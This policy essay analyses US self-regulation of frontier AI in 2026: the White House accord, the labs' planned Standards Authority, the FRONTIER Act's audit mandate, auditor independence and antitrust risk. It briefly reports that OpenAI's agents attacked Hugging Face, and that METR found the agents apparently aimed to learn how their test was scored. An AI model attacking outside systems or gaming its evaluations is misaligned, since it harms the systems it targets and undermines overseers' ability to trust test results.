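While the European Commission was sending labs its first formal questions, the US government was leaving most oversight of frontier AI to the companies. In two weeks of September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a proposed federal audit requirement, news came out that three labs were planning their own standards body, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

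Reactions to the accord differed sharply. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the accord was in many ways a positive step. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### An accord without penalties

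The White House accord of 29 September is one page long and describes four layers of controls and audits. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's task force agreed on some. The table uses the White House statement that Stan reports.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
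| Outside check | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board | "Aim" to hold a meeting of an independent committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin finds nothing in the accord that compels a company to change its behaviour. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and Martin applies the same standard to the accord. The signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government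 lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

The December dates partly fix this, since outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But a lab could meet the deadline by hiring a small consultancy on 30 December to spend two days reading its policies.

Some signatories already had the internal team, and it didn't always help. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The accord tries to address this with the board committee, which would hear about problems that executives might prefer to overlook.

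Martin's larger objection is that the accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. A company will move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety is worth as much to it as the next dollar spent on a better model, and the accord doesn't make safety failures more expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a leaked filing that Martin cites, so it badly needs new products to sell.

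The accord is still not cooperation in the sense used here. The companies promised to do more than federal law requires, but none of the dated commitments obliges them to show the government what the auditors find. The task force has not offered them lighter supervision, and there is little supervision to lighten without a federal mandate.

Whether the accord is capture depends first on what it is compared with. Carpenter and Moss's test starts from a definite account of the public interest, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI that could serve as one. The accord is a small gain for the public compared with having no federal rules, but a big retreat from a plan the White House had been working on.

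### The regulator that the White House didn't create

Before the accord, the White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells a report by The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, draws on the same report but says only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since officials who disliked the plan could have cited the two chief executives' objections.

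The best evidence of corrosive capture in the United States is that two powerful companies objected to public oversight, the plan for it failed, and both then signed a voluntary pledge.

I would still not call capture proven, mainly because the causation is uncertain. President Trump might have shelved the order even if Zuckerberg and Huang had said nothing. He opposes federal legislation on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus in Congress was "elusive", as Duball reports. The account of the order's collapse also comes from anonymous sources. And a draft order shows what some officials wanted, so it is a poor substitute for a statute as a measure of the public interest.

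If industry pressure did stop the order, it didn't come from the early builders. Meta was late to publish a safety framework and refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice. Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that train models, so it would lose sales if they slowed down. The early builders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may have had selfish reasons for wanting a body with federal oversight, because they could have complied more easily than Meta with a regulator that adopted their existing tests. But they were asking for more government supervision, and they didn't get it.

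A separate worry is that the pledge could forestall a law, which a joint pledge is more likely to do than one company's programme. The pledge doesn't cover the whole industry, because Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed it. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. If Congress treats the pledge as a reason to wait, the pledge will have forestalled a law, whatever the signatories intended. But Congress was already failing to act, so its inaction alone won't show that the pledge was responsible.

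### A standards body of the labs' own

After the draft order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. The three companies then planned the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

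The authority would have four main jobs:

- support outside testing of models before their release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certify auditors and the firms they work for.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. CAISI already does some of this testing, but several members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

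The three labs took their idea from FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The commission has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal penalties to the commission. Most firms that trade for the public also have to belong to FINRA, so they can't escape its rules by resigning.

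The labs' plan would create the industry authority in this arrangement, but no public agency to oversee it. Even INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, had a federal regulator behind it. The authority's membership rules are also unsettled, and nobody has set out what it could do to a lab that broke a standard.

The most contentious part of the plan is which developers it covers. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority itself would set. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, with open-model developers subject to standards they had little part in writing.

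The initial exemption for Meta counts against the theory that the founders want to raise rivals' costs, because they would then surely want their largest rival covered from the start. But they may have no way to make Meta join, and the benchmark could raise Meta's costs later. Suppose the authority requires six weeks of outside testing for any model above a certain score. The founders release most of their models through their own services and could plan around the delay. A developer that gives its model away earns little from it directly and might find the cost of testing hard to justify. Whether that would be capture depends on whether models above the score are dangerous enough to need the test.

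There is no standard to examine yet, so it is too early to call the move capture. The authority's power to certify auditors deserves the closest attention. Illinois will begin requiring annual audits of large developers in 2028. If the state accepted only auditors certified by the authority, a private body founded by three of the audited companies would decide who could check compliance with a public law. Illinois has announced no such plan, but legislators often borrow an existing list of qualified people because writing a new one is slow.

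One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person argued that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The warning is fair, but it applies as much to governments' own institutes as to the labs' plan.

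### The bill that would make audits compulsory

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington in mid-September. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal mandate for third parties to assess developers' work. Because the audits would examine the models, they sound closer to third-party evaluation than to a check on whether a firm follows its own rules.

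Of the three arrangements, this bill is the hardest to describe as capture. Requiring outside checks would move policy towards the public interest as usually understood, unless the details undid the effect. OpenAI's support doesn't change that. The bill also covers only the largest companies, so it would be hard to use against start-ups.

The endorsement may be weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. Supporting a bill commits a company to very little if the bill is unlikely to pass, and in September neither the president nor the speaker was pushing for AI legislation. A company that wanted to look responsible without taking on new obligations could have made the same speech. However, OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, which included an audit requirement and became law. Better evidence will come if the FRONTIER Act moves forward and lobbyists start arguing over its wording. OpenAI could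 easily meet an audit mandate that let each developer choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor may see.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

All three arrangements rely on outside auditors, but the accord leaves the auditors' independence almost entirely up to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's examples are an auditor that reviews controls it helped design, and one that accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

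Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them. The criticism is still correct, but auditors are also an industry with an interest in what the standards require.

Letting an AI lab choose its auditor can make serious flaws less likely to be reported, even if no auditor lies. Suppose four firms offer audits, and their chances of reporting a serious flaw are 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent. If a public body assigns the auditor at random, the chance that the flaw is reported is 50 per cent. If the lab knows the firms' reputations and wants a clean report, it picks the last firm, and the chance falls to 20 per cent. The strict firms then lose business, which gives them a reason to become more lenient.

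Industrial Bio-Test, the laboratory that softened a finding when its largest customer asked, was a real case of this kind in drug testing. Arthur Andersen was one in financial auditing. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting work there. Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, having independent directors hire the auditor, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms, though companies still pay for their own audits.

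*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a bigger change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers ran the two-year trial with the state regulator at 473 plants. In the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid it a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

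The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Chimney emissions are also far easier to measure than an AI model's tendency to deceive. But the trial is unusually strong evidence that honest auditing depends on who hires the auditor, and the remedy doesn't require the regulator to have AI expertise. A fund that every lab paid into and a body outside the labs that assigned the auditors would be enough to start.

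Under the accord, companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but need only aim to convene the independent board committee by the end of January. A company without such a committee can therefore let its managers choose the auditor before any independent director can object. The minimum internal standards, which the company will write itself, are also due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditor may begin work without knowing what it will measure the company against.

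An auditor's access matters as much as its independence, because an honest auditor with poor access can miss a problem that a compliant one might ignore. An audit would satisfy the accord even at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, where the auditor depends on what the company supplies. Readers would be helped if each auditor had to state the level it worked at and list the records it asked for and didn't get. Stating the level would take almost no work, and the list would embarrass only a company that had refused something.

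### Influence that leaves no trace in a rule

The test for capture works best when a rule can be compared with an earlier draft, but much influence happens before there is a draft. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how companies affect regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions officials consider at all. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned officials' tendency to defer to people with high status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts' main fear was that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none, or to regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

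These are a small group's opinions about how influence works, and they don't measure how often it succeeds. They do suggest looking for influence that lobbying records would not capture. For example, the accord changed the public question from whether Congress should require audits to whether six companies would hire auditors by New Year's Eve.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A lab that can show its own tests appears to have safety under control, and it defines what counts as safe through those tests.

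President Trump reasoned in much this way at the signing. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers and said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, as Duball reports. This is some evidence against the hope that early oversight leads to law, since the labs' voluntary work became an argument for leaving them alone. But California's legislators had considered the same voluntary work a year earlier and made it compulsory. Politicians can therefore use the argument Yew and Judge describe, but the existence of safety tests doesn't determine whether they will. Their paper also describes what safety work can do for a company, which doesn't establish why the company did it, since one that sincerely wanted regulation would have built many of the same tests.

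The movement of people between institutions is easier to document. Some contributors to Carnegie's guide now work for labs or the state, but the planned Standards Authority is a more striking example. According to 李, its working group considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. The group also considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, an evaluator that the authority's standards could affect directly.

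For the top jobs, the group discussed people from both parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group had not yet contacted some of them, so the list is better evidence of whom the founders wanted than of who would accept.

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and anyone who does will have worked with the labs. Excluding them all would leave the authority with advisers who couldn't tell a good test from a bad one. But an adviser who hopes for a job at a lab may soften a criticism of it. Disclosure of ties to labs and a waiting period before moving between the authority and a lab would reduce that risk.

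### When rivals write standards together

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell or to shut out other firms, and a joint safety standard can do either. In 1980, for example, American makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a widely used private fire-safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. Fire safety was a legitimate concern, but the steel makers used it to keep a rival product out of buildings. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the association's private process did not protect the leading steel company from antitrust liability.

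Open-model developers could fear something similar from the Standards Authority. For instance, a standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release might make sense for safety, but it would also rule out every model that people can download.

Antitrust law may also stop labs from doing something useful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that labs can work together on safety. Martin notes that the accord's only firm wording is the companies' statement that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". It isn't clear whether Trump's signature endorses Amodei's request, but Martin thinks companies could plausibly read it as a signal that federal enforcers would not intervene. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the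 two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the task force. That may reassure the labs, although a signal isn't a legal exemption and a later administration could take a different view.

Letting rivals coordinate is risky for the public when no agency checks what they agree to. Brokerage firms coordinate through FINRA, but a federal commission reviews its rules first. A similar antitrust waiver for AI labs, limited to safety standards that a public body had approved after hearing from open-model developers, would answer most of the objection, but it would also bring back the public supervisor that the White House decided against.

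### The case for letting the labs go first

Defenders of self-regulation have a good reply to much of this, which is that no well-designed regulator was available in 2026. The president opposed a law, Congress was deadlocked, and the White House had told the labs to work out standards themselves. A lab that waited for a mandate would have kept improving its models with no federal standard to follow. On this view, the Standards Authority fills a gap that the labs did not create and had asked the government to fill.

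The defence is strongest for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and weakest for Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the public version. It also holds only for a limited time. A private standard can be a useful stopgap until officials are ready to act, and they can then copy it. But the longer it runs, the more companies, auditors and advisers will depend on it, and the harder it will be to replace with something stricter.

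The other main argument for self-regulation is expertise. Labs know their models better than anyone else, and rules written without them could require tests that measure nothing useful. The history of drug and bank regulation supports using what companies know, but it gives much less support to letting them judge the results, as supervisors found when banks estimated their own risks. An AI lab can explain how its model works without also choosing the auditor, setting the pass mark or deciding what to publish.

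The voluntary years also produced people outside the labs who can do some of the judging. METR, which was testing models for developers before any law required it, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face had concluded that they were after the answers. METR could reach an independent view only because some people outside the labs already knew how to read such agents' records. This is a benefit of building oversight early, and evidence against the president's remark that outsiders can hardly get into these models.

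But METR could investigate only what it could see, and no federal law gives an evaluator the right to a lab's records. California's attorney general, who does have legal powers, is still in court over what OpenAI has withheld. If a federal law required audits and guaranteed access, evaluators could use the skills they gained from voluntary evaluations to audit a lab that would rather keep them out.
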